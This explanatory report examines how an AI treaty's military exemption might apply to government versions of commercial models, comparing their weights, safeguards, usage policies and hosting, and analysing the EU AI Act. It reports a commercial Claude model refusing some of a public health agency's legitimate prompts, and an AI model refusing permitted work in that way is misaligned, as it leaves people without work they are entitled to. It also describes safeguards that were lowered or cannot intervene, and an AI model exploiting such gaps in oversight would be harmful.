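# Would a treaty count government versions of commercial AI models as military systems?

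## What would a treaty be classifying, and why does it matter?

AI companies sell their large models to banks, schools and the general public, and supply versions of the same models, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov and OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov, to governments and armed forces. A government variant is a version that the company has retrained, reconfigured or separately hosted for official users, and its base model is the commercial model from which the company made it. Diplomats and researchers have proposed treaties that would limit or inspect the development of the most capable AI. Such a treaty might well exempt military systems, because states guard their defences from foreign inspectors. Its drafters would then have to decide whether a government variant is a military system or another product of civilian development.

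That choice determines who may inspect what. It is hard to make because the word "model" covers several different things. A company makes and delivers a model in steps, and a government variant can start to differ from its base model at almost any of them.

### From training run to product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples. The model is a network of connected nodes, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of various connections. These strengths, called weights, are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system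 from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it used, counted in FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Engineers often also use "base model" to mean the raw product of pre-training, but the base model of a government variant is normally the finished commercial model, with all its later training.

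That later training is called post-training. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a chosen set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions radiological images, but an army could just as easily use intelligence reports. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the others. Companies also use post-training to teach the model to refuse certain requests. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), when lawmakers first took up compute thresholds, the standard view was that pre-training used about 99 percent of the compute budget. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent of the total, and many expected its share to grow.

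Training produces a file of weights. A company can copy the file, and the copy behaves like the original until someone trains it further or runs it with different instructions.

A company that sells AI to a bank builds a system around the model file. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The system includes a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives with each user's request. An engineer can change how the model behaves in an afternoon by rewriting this prompt, without altering the weights. The company also adds safeguards, such as filters that detect and block harmful requests or answers. These filters are separate from refusals, which are trained into the weights, so a customer can receive a version with lighter filters and unchanged refusals, or the reverse. Developers now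 spread protective measures across training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this practice defence-in-depth. The phrase "the model with its protections removed" is therefore ambiguous for classification, because it could describe changes at several steps.

The company may host the weights on servers it controls and sell access over the internet, install them on a customer's own network, or publish them for anyone to download. Hosting affects whether the company can see what users ask, and on a closed military network it may not be able to. The last part is the usage policy, the contract terms that set out what a customer may do with the model. Because the policy is only a contract, the company can grant one customer an exception without changing the model or where it runs.

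The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how developers build, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most advanced models. An inspector would usually have to ask the company where a particular variant departed from its base model.

### The run, the weights and the deployed system

A treaty could apply its rules to the training run, the weights it produces, or the system people use.

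A training run happens in particular data centres over a particular period, and inspectors could in principle watch the chips while it lasts. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters (the weights and similar numbers), and they expressly include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Under this definition, a government variant that has been retrained has had at least two runs. The initial run served every customer, because the company usually wants a model it can sell to everyone, and the later one served only the army. A variant that differs from its base model only in its system prompt, filters or hosting has no run of its own, because none of those changes alters a parameter.

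A model's weights are a file that people can copy, move or steal. If the army's copy has had extra training, there is a case for calling it military, because its weights differ from the commercial version's and it exists only for the army. The case is weaker if most of the copy's abilities still come from the original training, as they may. If the company has changed no weights, the army and the banks hold identical files, and an inspector could call one of them military only because of where it was stored.

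The deployed system is easier to classify as military, because soldiers use it on a military network under terms that their ministry negotiated. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that the abilities and risks of powerful systems increasingly come from the software around the models and the computing power that runs them, as well as from the models themselves. A treaty that covered only model weights could therefore miss much of what makes an army's system dangerous.

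So a single variant can come from a civilian initial training run, have weights whose status is open to argument, and be part of a plainly military system. Nobody can say whether the variant is military until the treaty specifies which of the three it classifies.

### What a military exemption takes out

A military exemption is a clause that excludes military, defence or national security activity from a treaty or law. Diplomats are already drawing this kind of boundary in texts weaker than a treaty. On 25 November 2026, a United Nations committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft AI governance resolution that concerns discussion of "non-military uses" of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

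The word "uses" matters there because an exemption for military use exempts soldiers from rules about what people may do with AI, but doesn't affect rules about how companies build it. An exemption for military development also covers training.

The distinction follows an older argument in domestic regulation, described by Ball and Ramakrishnan. Supporters of use-based rules want model developers to be free to experiment, so they place duties first on whoever applies the technology. Supporters of model-based rules place duties on developers and not on users. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize both approaches and would instead regulate the large companies as entities. They argue that rules on use still burden developers by discouraging customers from adopting the product, and that rules on models depend on technical measures that soon go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed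 in September 2024, took the model-based approach. It would have required safety plans from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that did not depend on who the eventual customer was.

The effect of a military exemption depends on what the treaty governs and what the exemption covers. If the rules govern use, the exemption is fairly easy to apply. The army's use is exempt, the bank's is not, and nobody needs to ask where the model came from. If the rules govern development but the exemption covers only use, it has almost no effect, because the initial training run must pass inspection whatever the army does afterwards. The exemption is harder to apply if the rules govern development and it covers "military systems". Somebody then has to trace a finished system back to the training that produced it and decide how much of that training is exempt.

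Proposals for limiting the most capable AI would mostly restrict its development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends rigorous oversight of development above a threshold of training compute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such agreements might end, assumes a cap on training compute throughout. Scher and colleagues explain the focus on development most directly, arguing that once somebody has trained a system that could do catastrophic harm in use, governments must control its use as well as further training, and that controls on use would have to be more invasive. A treaty built on that reasoning cannot deal with military systems by exempting only their use.

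Drafters could avoid the problem by exempting nothing. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary of the 2025 proposal, recommends that the treaty ideally cover models "for civilian or military use". Drafters could instead limit compute for military AI only, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes, partly to spare civilian innovation. That plan would need the same line between military and civilian models as a military exemption, but a company that wanted to escape the limit would call its model civilian rather than military.

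### One model, two customers

A hypothetical treaty requires international inspectors to examine every training run above a certain size, but exempts "military systems" without defining them. A company completes a run above that size and sells the resulting model to banks. An army orders a copy. The company retrains the copy on the army's documents, removes some of its refusals and installs it on the army's network.

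| | The banks' version | The army's version |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training run | One run, above the treaty's limit | The same run |
| Later training | The company's usual post-training | The same, plus a further run on army documents |
| Weights | The original file | An altered copy |
| Deployed system | Company servers, standard filters, standard usage policy | Army network, different filters, negotiated usage policy |

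The company might tell the inspectors that the initial run was a step in making a military system, and that they have no right to see it. If the inspectors accept this, the exemption also covers the civilian base model, and the banks' version escapes inspection too, because there was only one run to inspect. The company's argument would be stronger if the army had placed its order before the run began, or had paid for part of it. One modest defence contract could shield a run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If the army had taken the model with its weights unchanged, an exemption for those weights would cover the same file that the banks use.

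This would damage trust between governments as well as the inspection of one company. Scher and colleagues treat assurance that no party is running a secret project as a key aim of their agreement, and they expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A large run behind a military exemption would look much like a secret project to a rival government.

The inspectors might equally decide that the army's version is a commercial model with some extra training, and so still within their remit. They would then ask to inspect that extra training, which means seeing the army's documents and perhaps the altered weights and the network that holds them. Because the state regards this system as its own defence, it may refuse, or it may foresee the demand and never sign. Finke argues that a party becomes more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little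 sovereignty.

How serious that error is depends on what the parties fear. Finke also points out that states accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, an unprecedented intrusion at the time, because they took the danger of nuclear war seriously. Finke lists military AI and the failure of mutual deterrence among the risks that signatories might want an agreement to reduce. A government with those worries might not consider it an error to inspect the army's version.

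In a case this simple, careful wording could avoid both outcomes by opening the initial run to inspectors and exempting the further run and the deployed system. That works so long as the company finished the initial run for general sale and the army's additions were small. It works less well if the army's data went into pre-training, or if the further run rivalled the initial one in scale.

### A question of drafting

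As of early December 2026, no treaty in force limits the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Two months earlier, Singapore had proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). The UN has a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but Stokel-Walker writes that their task is to assess evidence and build agreement (*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). The Council of Europe (2026) counts 21 signatories to its AI convention, a legally binding text about human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

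Talks on military AI have not filled the gap. Negotiations in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November without a mandate for binding rules, according to *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026).

No treaty body has had to rule on how a limit on frontier development applies to a government variant. The drafters of such a limit could choose among three main tests. A lineage test classifies a variant by the model it descends from, so an army's version would have the same status as a bank's version of the same model. A compute test classifies it by how much training compute the company added to the base model. A function test classifies it by what it is designed for, what it is used for, or who uses it, so inspectors would examine the army and its tasks.

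## How do government versions differ from the commercial models?

To apply any of these tests, an inspector would first have to know what the company changed when it made the government version. A lawsuit between Anthropic and the US government made many details of Claude Gov public, but for most rival products the only public evidence is launch notices, which list features and security certificates and rarely mention the model itself. Some products are the ordinary commercial model on a government-approved server, while at least one probably has its own weights.

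### The products and their names

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025, and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has used Claude Gov since March 2025. In July 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The Intercept based the article on more than 400 pages of contract documents it sued to obtain.

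In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff of more than 3 million access to commercial AI products for unclassified work. *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* announced Google's Gemini for Government as the first product. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government were added on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The Pentagon had made its Grok agreement with the developer, xAI, but the Department of War's launch notice lists Starshield AI as the supplier. The armed forces also use commercial models on classified networks, where the suppliers and deployment methods can differ.

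Anthropic has two government products with similar names. Claude Gov is a set of models for classified networks. Claude for Government is an application for federal, state and local agencies that runs commercial Claude models on a platform approved for sensitive unclassified data. Anthropic lists them as separate products in *Responsible AI that meets government needs* and on its current product page, *Claude for government*.

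Other sources confuse the two. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that Anthropic had agreed in August 2025 to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The purchase guide from Carahsoft, the reseller that handled the offer, instead lists Claude for Government and Claude for Enterprise, at a nominal price of $1. The court probably used the wrong name. The error didn't affect the lawsuit, but an inspector who made it would mistake a commercial model for a national security one, or the reverse.

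### Weights

In June 2025 Anthropic described Claude Gov as a custom set of models it had built using feedback from government customers. It said these models refuse less often than its other models when handling classified information, and understand intelligence and defence documents better. It also said they are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and better at interpreting complex cybersecurity data.

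Anthropic did not explain how it produced these differences. A developer can reduce refusals to some extent with a new system prompt, and can improve work on defence documents by letting the model look things up. Greater proficiency in a dialect is harder to get without further training. Claude Gov's weights therefore probably differ from those of any commercial Claude model, but this is an inference from the company's sales description. Anthropic has not disclosed the training compute or data, or whether it started from a finished commercial model or a copy saved partway through training. The starting point would affect how a lineage test treated Claude Gov.

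In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian agency, was using a commercial Claude model that refused some of its prompts. Government lawyers later cited the refusals against Anthropic, and the district court attributed them to the CDC's having the general commercial model instead of a specially tailored Claude Gov model. This is some independent evidence that the two models behave differently, though nobody seems to have published a comparison of them on the same prompts. After the refusals, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work, so it may have been able to lift the refusals without supplying a different model. The episode also shows that public health officials can need a model that refuses less, so a low refusal rate is weak evidence that a model is military.

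Anthropic tells customers that it updates Claude for Government with its latest commercial releases. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reports that Teresa Carlson, the company's head of public sector, said in September 2026 that Fable 5.1, then its newest frontier model, was available there. The desktop version uses the same application that commercial customers have, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026). Nothing in these accounts suggests that the government version has separate weights from the commercial models.

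Carlson also said that Anthropic would offer two of its other models, Mythos and Opus, "on the high side", which usually means on classified networks. She did not say whether the company would retrain them first. If it does not, agencies will have commercial weights on classified networks alongside the Claude Gov models.

OpenAI's first government product differed from the commercial version mainly in where it was hosted. ChatGPT Gov let agencies run GPT-4o, the company's flagship model at the time, in their own Microsoft cloud (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Gov*, 2025). It included many of the features business customers had, and OpenAI mentioned no retraining.

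Accounts of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil appear to conflict over whether it differs from the commercial version. On 9 February 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, OpenAI promised a "custom version of ChatGPT". Two days later Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that the company was offering the same ChatGPT available to non-military users, with the standard guardrails, so it might refuse some prompts. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI customised the product around the model but did not change its weights. The Department of War's notice of the August launch is consistent with this, describing "a familiar commercial experience" in a secure environment, although it also says the product is "tailored to warfighter needs". However, OpenAI could have changed the model in the more than six months between the report and the launch. In a later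 article, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), Vincent calls the models on GenAI.mil "government-tuned" but does not explain how they were tuned.

Even less is public about the other two products on the platform. An official article, Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, describes Gemini for Government as a "specialized version" of Gemini. The features the Department of War advertises are document retrieval, in which software finds relevant text and adds it to the model's input, and grounding in Google Search. An engineer can add both without changing the model's weights. The department's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* describes the planned Grok systems as "based on the Grok family of models", which would fit either an exact copy or a heavily retrained model. The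 launch notice lists a choice of reasoning modes, customisable workspaces and reusable "playbooks".

Albergotti reported that by February 2026, Google and xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for all lawful purposes and had "even removed some model-level restrictions". He did not say which restrictions, or whether the companies removed them by retraining the models or by changing instructions and filters. The companies did not respond to his request for comment, so the claim rests on one report.

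The military could also influence the commercial models. The Intercept found that, under the July 2025 contracts, all four companies may receive test datasets for defence tasks and briefings on missions and threats, partly to inform how they develop and release their technology. The Pentagon hoped this would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. That phrase could refer to special variants or to the companies' main models. If a company used a military test set to steer the training of its next general model, part of that civilian model's development would have served a military purpose. OpenAI has promised not to train its public or commercial models on data from GenAI.mil. That promise covers what staff type and upload on the platform, but not obviously the datasets and briefings OpenAI receives under a separate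 contract.

Outsiders cannot settle these questions from test results either. Developers often release a system card, a report on capabilities and risks, with a new model, but no company appears to have published one for a government variant. Anthropic stated that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but its announcement contained no results. The Pentagon runs its own tests before it approves each Claude model for operational use. According to the district court, evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers, while Anthropic only responds to feedback and requests. Those results would help show how much Claude Gov differs from the commercial model, but they are not public.

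### The disputed "Mission Models" clause

An expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract required the company to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as OpenAI models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates", but does not specify which requests they should stop refusing. The Intercept published the text in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. When its reporters asked ChatGPT, the consumer version, to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, it declined.

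OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that they agreed to this definition. An OpenAI spokesperson said the document was an earlier draft, the company had rejected the language, and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

There are reasons to doubt that account, some of which came from the government. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A separate document shows that both parties agreed to an expanded version with the same number on 6 February 2026. When the reporters asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that they had the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer. Days afterwards,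 the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

The denials concern only the phrase about refusals and leave open whether Mission Models exist. OpenAI's contract of 27 February 2026, which extended its services to classified networks, has a section under the same heading about testing and refining them, but the government redacted all of the section's text. There is fairly good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refuses, and that its agreement with OpenAI kept some kind of work on Mission Models. The evidence does not establish that OpenAI delivered a model with fewer refusals or changed any weights to make one.

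Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards". Her prediction may be right, but the clause mentions only refusals, not the filters around the model. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said that it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. A safety-trained model that refused fewer military requests would be consistent with that statement.

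### Safeguards

In the lawsuit, the district court described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: training that makes the model follow human intentions more reliably, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov has only some of this protection. Its monitoring safeguard records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot block answers or otherwise affect the model's behaviour.

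A soldier and a bank clerk who typed the same dangerous request could therefore get different results even if their models had identical weights. A filter might stop the exchange on the commercial version. On Claude Gov, only the model's training could stop it, and Anthropic has relaxed that training, or at least its effects, for classified material.

OpenAI says it took a different approach on classified networks, where it runs its own "safety stack", the filters and other protective software around the model, and keeps full discretion over what the stack contains. It says it can run and update classifiers, programs that sort requests and answers into permitted and forbidden kinds, to check that the Pentagon stays within agreed limits. Other laboratories, it said, had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's findings about Claude Gov partly support that claim.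 But OpenAI was defending a controversial contract the day after signing it, and nobody outside the arrangement has described how the stack works in practice. The Intercept reports that the contract's section on "System Oversight", which might explain this, is entirely redacted.

The contract papers released so far for Google and xAI contain no oversight section. This is only weak evidence that those companies have less control, because the government had not yet handed over their agreements for classified networks.

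For the unclassified GenAI.mil, OpenAI promised safeguards "at the model and platform level" that would support all lawful uses. The Pentagon's launch notices for ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government do not cover filters. Anthropic has not made clear whether Claude for Government includes the full commercial safeguards along with the commercial models.

### Usage policies

The terms for Claude Gov were looser than the commercial ones well before the dispute began. The district court found that by January 2026, the policy that applied to the Pentagon allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and carry out some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The policy was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the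 model.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon insisted on a right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that similar wording go into every department contract for AI services. The talks broke down, and on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth had the company designated a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for cases in which an adversary might sabotage or subvert national security systems.

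On 27 August 2026 the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold a separate designation the department had made under a different statute. By then the Pentagon was already replacing Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other suppliers, as Vincent reported. Users of Maven, a Palantir system, had switched to newer versions of ChatGPT and to Grok. It is not publicly known whether those versions of ChatGPT are Mission Models.

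OpenAI's classified-network contract accepts the Pentagon's wording, "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI added limits. It set out three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract's limit on weapons is narrower than the company's summary of it. The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If no such rule applied to a given weapon, that clause would not forbid the system from directing it.

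The Intercept concluded that the contract allows any use the government considers legal. OpenAI disputes this, arguing that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. It also argues that OpenAI's filters and cloud hosting add protection. On 2 March, OpenAI announced further contract wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. It also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

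ChatGPT Gov came with OpenAI's normal usage policies. Albergotti reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" standard on GenAI.mil. So one agency can get a commercial model under ordinary terms while another gets the same model with almost no contractual limits.

### Hosting

Government hosting is well documented because agencies need certificates to use a cloud service. Civilian agencies rely on FedRAMP, a federal programme that authorises cloud services, and the Pentagon uses numbered Impact Levels. Level 5 is the highest for sensitive unclassified data, and level 6 covers secret data. The products on GenAI.mil have level 5 approval.

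These certificates are a poor guide to the model itself. Anthropic explains to its customers that FedRAMP and the Impact Levels certify cloud services, and that a model is a software component running inside one. A company could put either an unchanged commercial model or a heavily retrained one in an Impact Level 5 environment, and the certificate would be the same.

Claude for Government runs inside a secure environment operated by the software company Palantir. Claude Gov runs on Amazon's cloud for classified work, and the Pentagon accessed it through Anthropic's partners. Until recently, the type of network was a fair indication of the type of model, with commercial Claude on unclassified systems and Claude Gov on classified ones. That distinction is becoming less reliable because Anthropic now lists Claude for Government as "in pilot" for classified environments.

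OpenAI limits its classified deployment to the cloud. It does not put models on edge devices (hardware in the field, such as the computer inside a drone), and it argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model there. This hosting restriction also limits use, but only if OpenAI is right to assume that a weapon could not take its instructions from a distant server.

Government hosting can also make a system less capable than its commercial version. One US official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home. On GenAI.mil, the official could not build agents, connect other software to the models or use them inside an email inbox. Claude for Government has no web or mobile version. Someone testing these systems from the outside might therefore find the military product weaker than the civilian one but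 learn little about the weights.

### Control after delivery

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic originally relied on a claim, made by Michael in a memo of 2 March 2026, that the company could disable its model or alter its behaviour in the middle of military operations. The evidence before the district court contradicted him. Once Anthropic provides the model to the department or a main contractor, it cannot access the model, change it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. The model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the department tests before deciding whether to install it.

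Most of this evidence came from sworn statements by Anthropic's own executives, who had an interest in the outcome. The government had strong reason to challenge these statements but produced no evidence against them. Its lawyers stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a running model and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. The evidence about control is therefore more reliable than the evidence about how Anthropic trained the model.

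A company with so little access can know little about what its model does. The Intercept reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Inspectors who relied on Anthropic's records would learn no more than the company knows about how the armed forces used Claude Gov.

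OpenAI's classified deployment is closer to a continuing service. The company says it runs and updates the safety software itself and keeps staff with security clearances "in the loop". Its contract allows OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in the field. If that description is accurate, OpenAI could observe and correct the system in ways that Anthropic could not with Claude Gov. An inspector could then learn more from the company, but the state would have more reason to object to the inspection.

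Agencies host ChatGPT Gov themselves and manage its security and privacy. Anthropic continues to supply new models to Claude for Government, and each agency's administrators choose which ones staff can use. Google and the supplier of Grok have not disclosed whether they can change, monitor or switch off their models on GenAI.mil.

### The products compared

The table gives the position as of late September 2026. "Undisclosed" means that neither the company nor the government has made the matter public.

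| Product | Weights | Safeguards | Usage policy | Hosting | Control after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Probably retrained; method, data and compute undisclosed | Monitoring that records risk scores but cannot intervene | Looser than commercial; bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Classified networks on Amazon's cloud | Anthropic has no access; customer approves each replacement |
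| Claude for Government | Commercial models, including Fable 5.1 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Palantir's FedRAMP High environment; classified version in pilot | Anthropic supplies new models; agencies choose among them |
| ChatGPT Gov | GPT-4o at launch; no retraining announced | Undisclosed | OpenAI's normal policies | Agency's own Microsoft cloud | Agency manages hosting; OpenAI's remaining access undisclosed |
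| ChatGPT Mil | Same as commercial in February 2026, according to Albergotti; since then undisclosed | Model and platform safeguards; details undisclosed | All lawful uses | GenAI.mil, Impact Level 5 | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI on classified networks | Undisclosed; definition of "Mission Models" disputed | OpenAI runs its own filters; details undisclosed | All lawful purposes, with stated red lines | Classified cloud only | OpenAI updates filters and has cleared staff involved |
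| Gemini for Government | "Specialized version"; changes to weights undisclosed | Some restrictions reportedly removed; details undisclosed | All lawful uses | GenAI.mil, Impact Level 5 | Undisclosed |
| Grok for Government | "Based on" Grok models; changes to weights undisclosed | Some restrictions reportedly removed; details undisclosed | All lawful uses | GenAI.mil, Impact Level 5 | Undisclosed |

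## What do existing AI laws and treaty proposals say about military versions?

None of the main AI laws and treaty drafts mentions a product like Claude Gov or ChatGPT Mil, but several contain a military clause. Whether a law or treaty has such a clause affects how it applies to a commercial model that a company retrains for an army. The most detailed clause is in the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI passed in 2024.

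### The EU's military exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as anyone, whether an army or a private contractor, sells, supplies or uses them "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 but did not change this exclusion. A marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the wording now in force.

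The Act's military exemption covers systems used "with or without modification", so it depends on what a system is used for, regardless of which model it was built from or how much retraining or compute went into it. A defence ministry that plans supply convoys with an ordinary commercial chatbot is outside the Act for that use, and so is a ministry whose supplier has spent months adapting the model. If the supplier also sells the adapted version to the police, the Act applies to that version despite the retraining.

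The EU's lawmakers did not make the military exclusion depend on how much a system had been modified, although they had a test they could have used. Elsewhere in the Act, they defined a "substantial modification" as, roughly, a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

The word "exclusively" matters when a system has several kinds of customer. Recital 24 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, addresses these cases, though recitals only explain the Act's articles and are not binding by themselves. If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act applies and the company should comply, but the armed forces remain free to use the system for military purposes. If a company sells a system for civilian work and an army adopts it, with or without changes,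 the army's use is outside the Act. If someone uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies and that user should make sure the system complies.

To apply these rules, a regulator has to know how many systems there are. Suppose OpenAI offered both ChatGPT and ChatGPT Mil in Europe. If they are one system, it has both civilian and military purposes, and OpenAI must comply with the Act for all of it. If they are two, ChatGPT Mil is purely military and the Act doesn't apply to it. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, but a regulator can't use that definition to decide whether two deployments of the same weights are one system or two.

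A separate name, contract and server would probably be enough to make the government version a separate system under the EU AI Act. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents, so these would be the natural evidence. That gives the company some power to obtain the military exclusion through how it packages and describes the government version. The loss of coverage would be limited, because the Act would still cover the product the company sells to everyone else.

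The Act excludes national security but covers public security and policing, and a commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog warns that the two are difficult to tell apart in practice. An interior ministry that used a government variant against terrorism could plausibly claim either purpose. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices stress that regulators should interpret the exclusions narrowly to avoid undermining the Act's protective aims, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. On that approach, a variant that served both soldiers and border police would probably stay within the Act.

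Article 2(3) also exempts some systems hosted abroad. The Act would not apply if American forces in Germany used answers from a model running in Virginia only for military purposes and nobody had supplied that system in the EU. This exemption would presumably cover much of the Pentagon's use of commercial AI in Europe.

Critics have focused on systems that move from military to civilian use. A purely military system never goes through the EU AI Act's conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the rules. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that checking a system when it is released for civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data or trained the model. The article also includes the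 reply that defence systems already have to meet "de facto mandatory" procurement and certification standards.

Ajanovic's objection is strongest for a system that a contractor built for an army from the start. It is weaker for a government version of a commercial model, because the base model has usually been sold to civilians all along. Regulators may have had a chance to examine that base model, unless the military exclusion covers it too.

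### Does the exclusion cover the base model?

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many downstream systems, according to the definition quoted in *General-purpose AI models*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission says an AI agent built on such a model counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface.

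The military clauses of Article 2(3) refer only to "AI systems", while two nearby exclusions, for scientific research and for development before release, refer to "AI systems or AI models". Since the drafters named models where they wanted to exclude them, the military exclusion probably covers an army's system but not the general-purpose model it is built on. On that reading, a company that sells a model to European banks would have the same duties for that model even if an army also bought a copy.

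This reading is probably right, but it depends heavily on two missing words. Negotiators settled Article 2(3) in the final stages of the talks on the Act, according to Verfassungsblog, and late drafting can leave unintended gaps. Recital 24 doesn't resolve the doubt, since it too refers only to systems.

The altered weights that the army receives are harder to classify. They may well be a general-purpose model in their own right, because a model retrained on intelligence reports can still write code and summarise contracts. Whether EU law treats them as a new model depends partly on how much compute the company used for the retraining. If they are a new model, the company might have duties under the Act once it places that model on the EU market. The Act defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, which could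 cover a sale to a European defence ministry.

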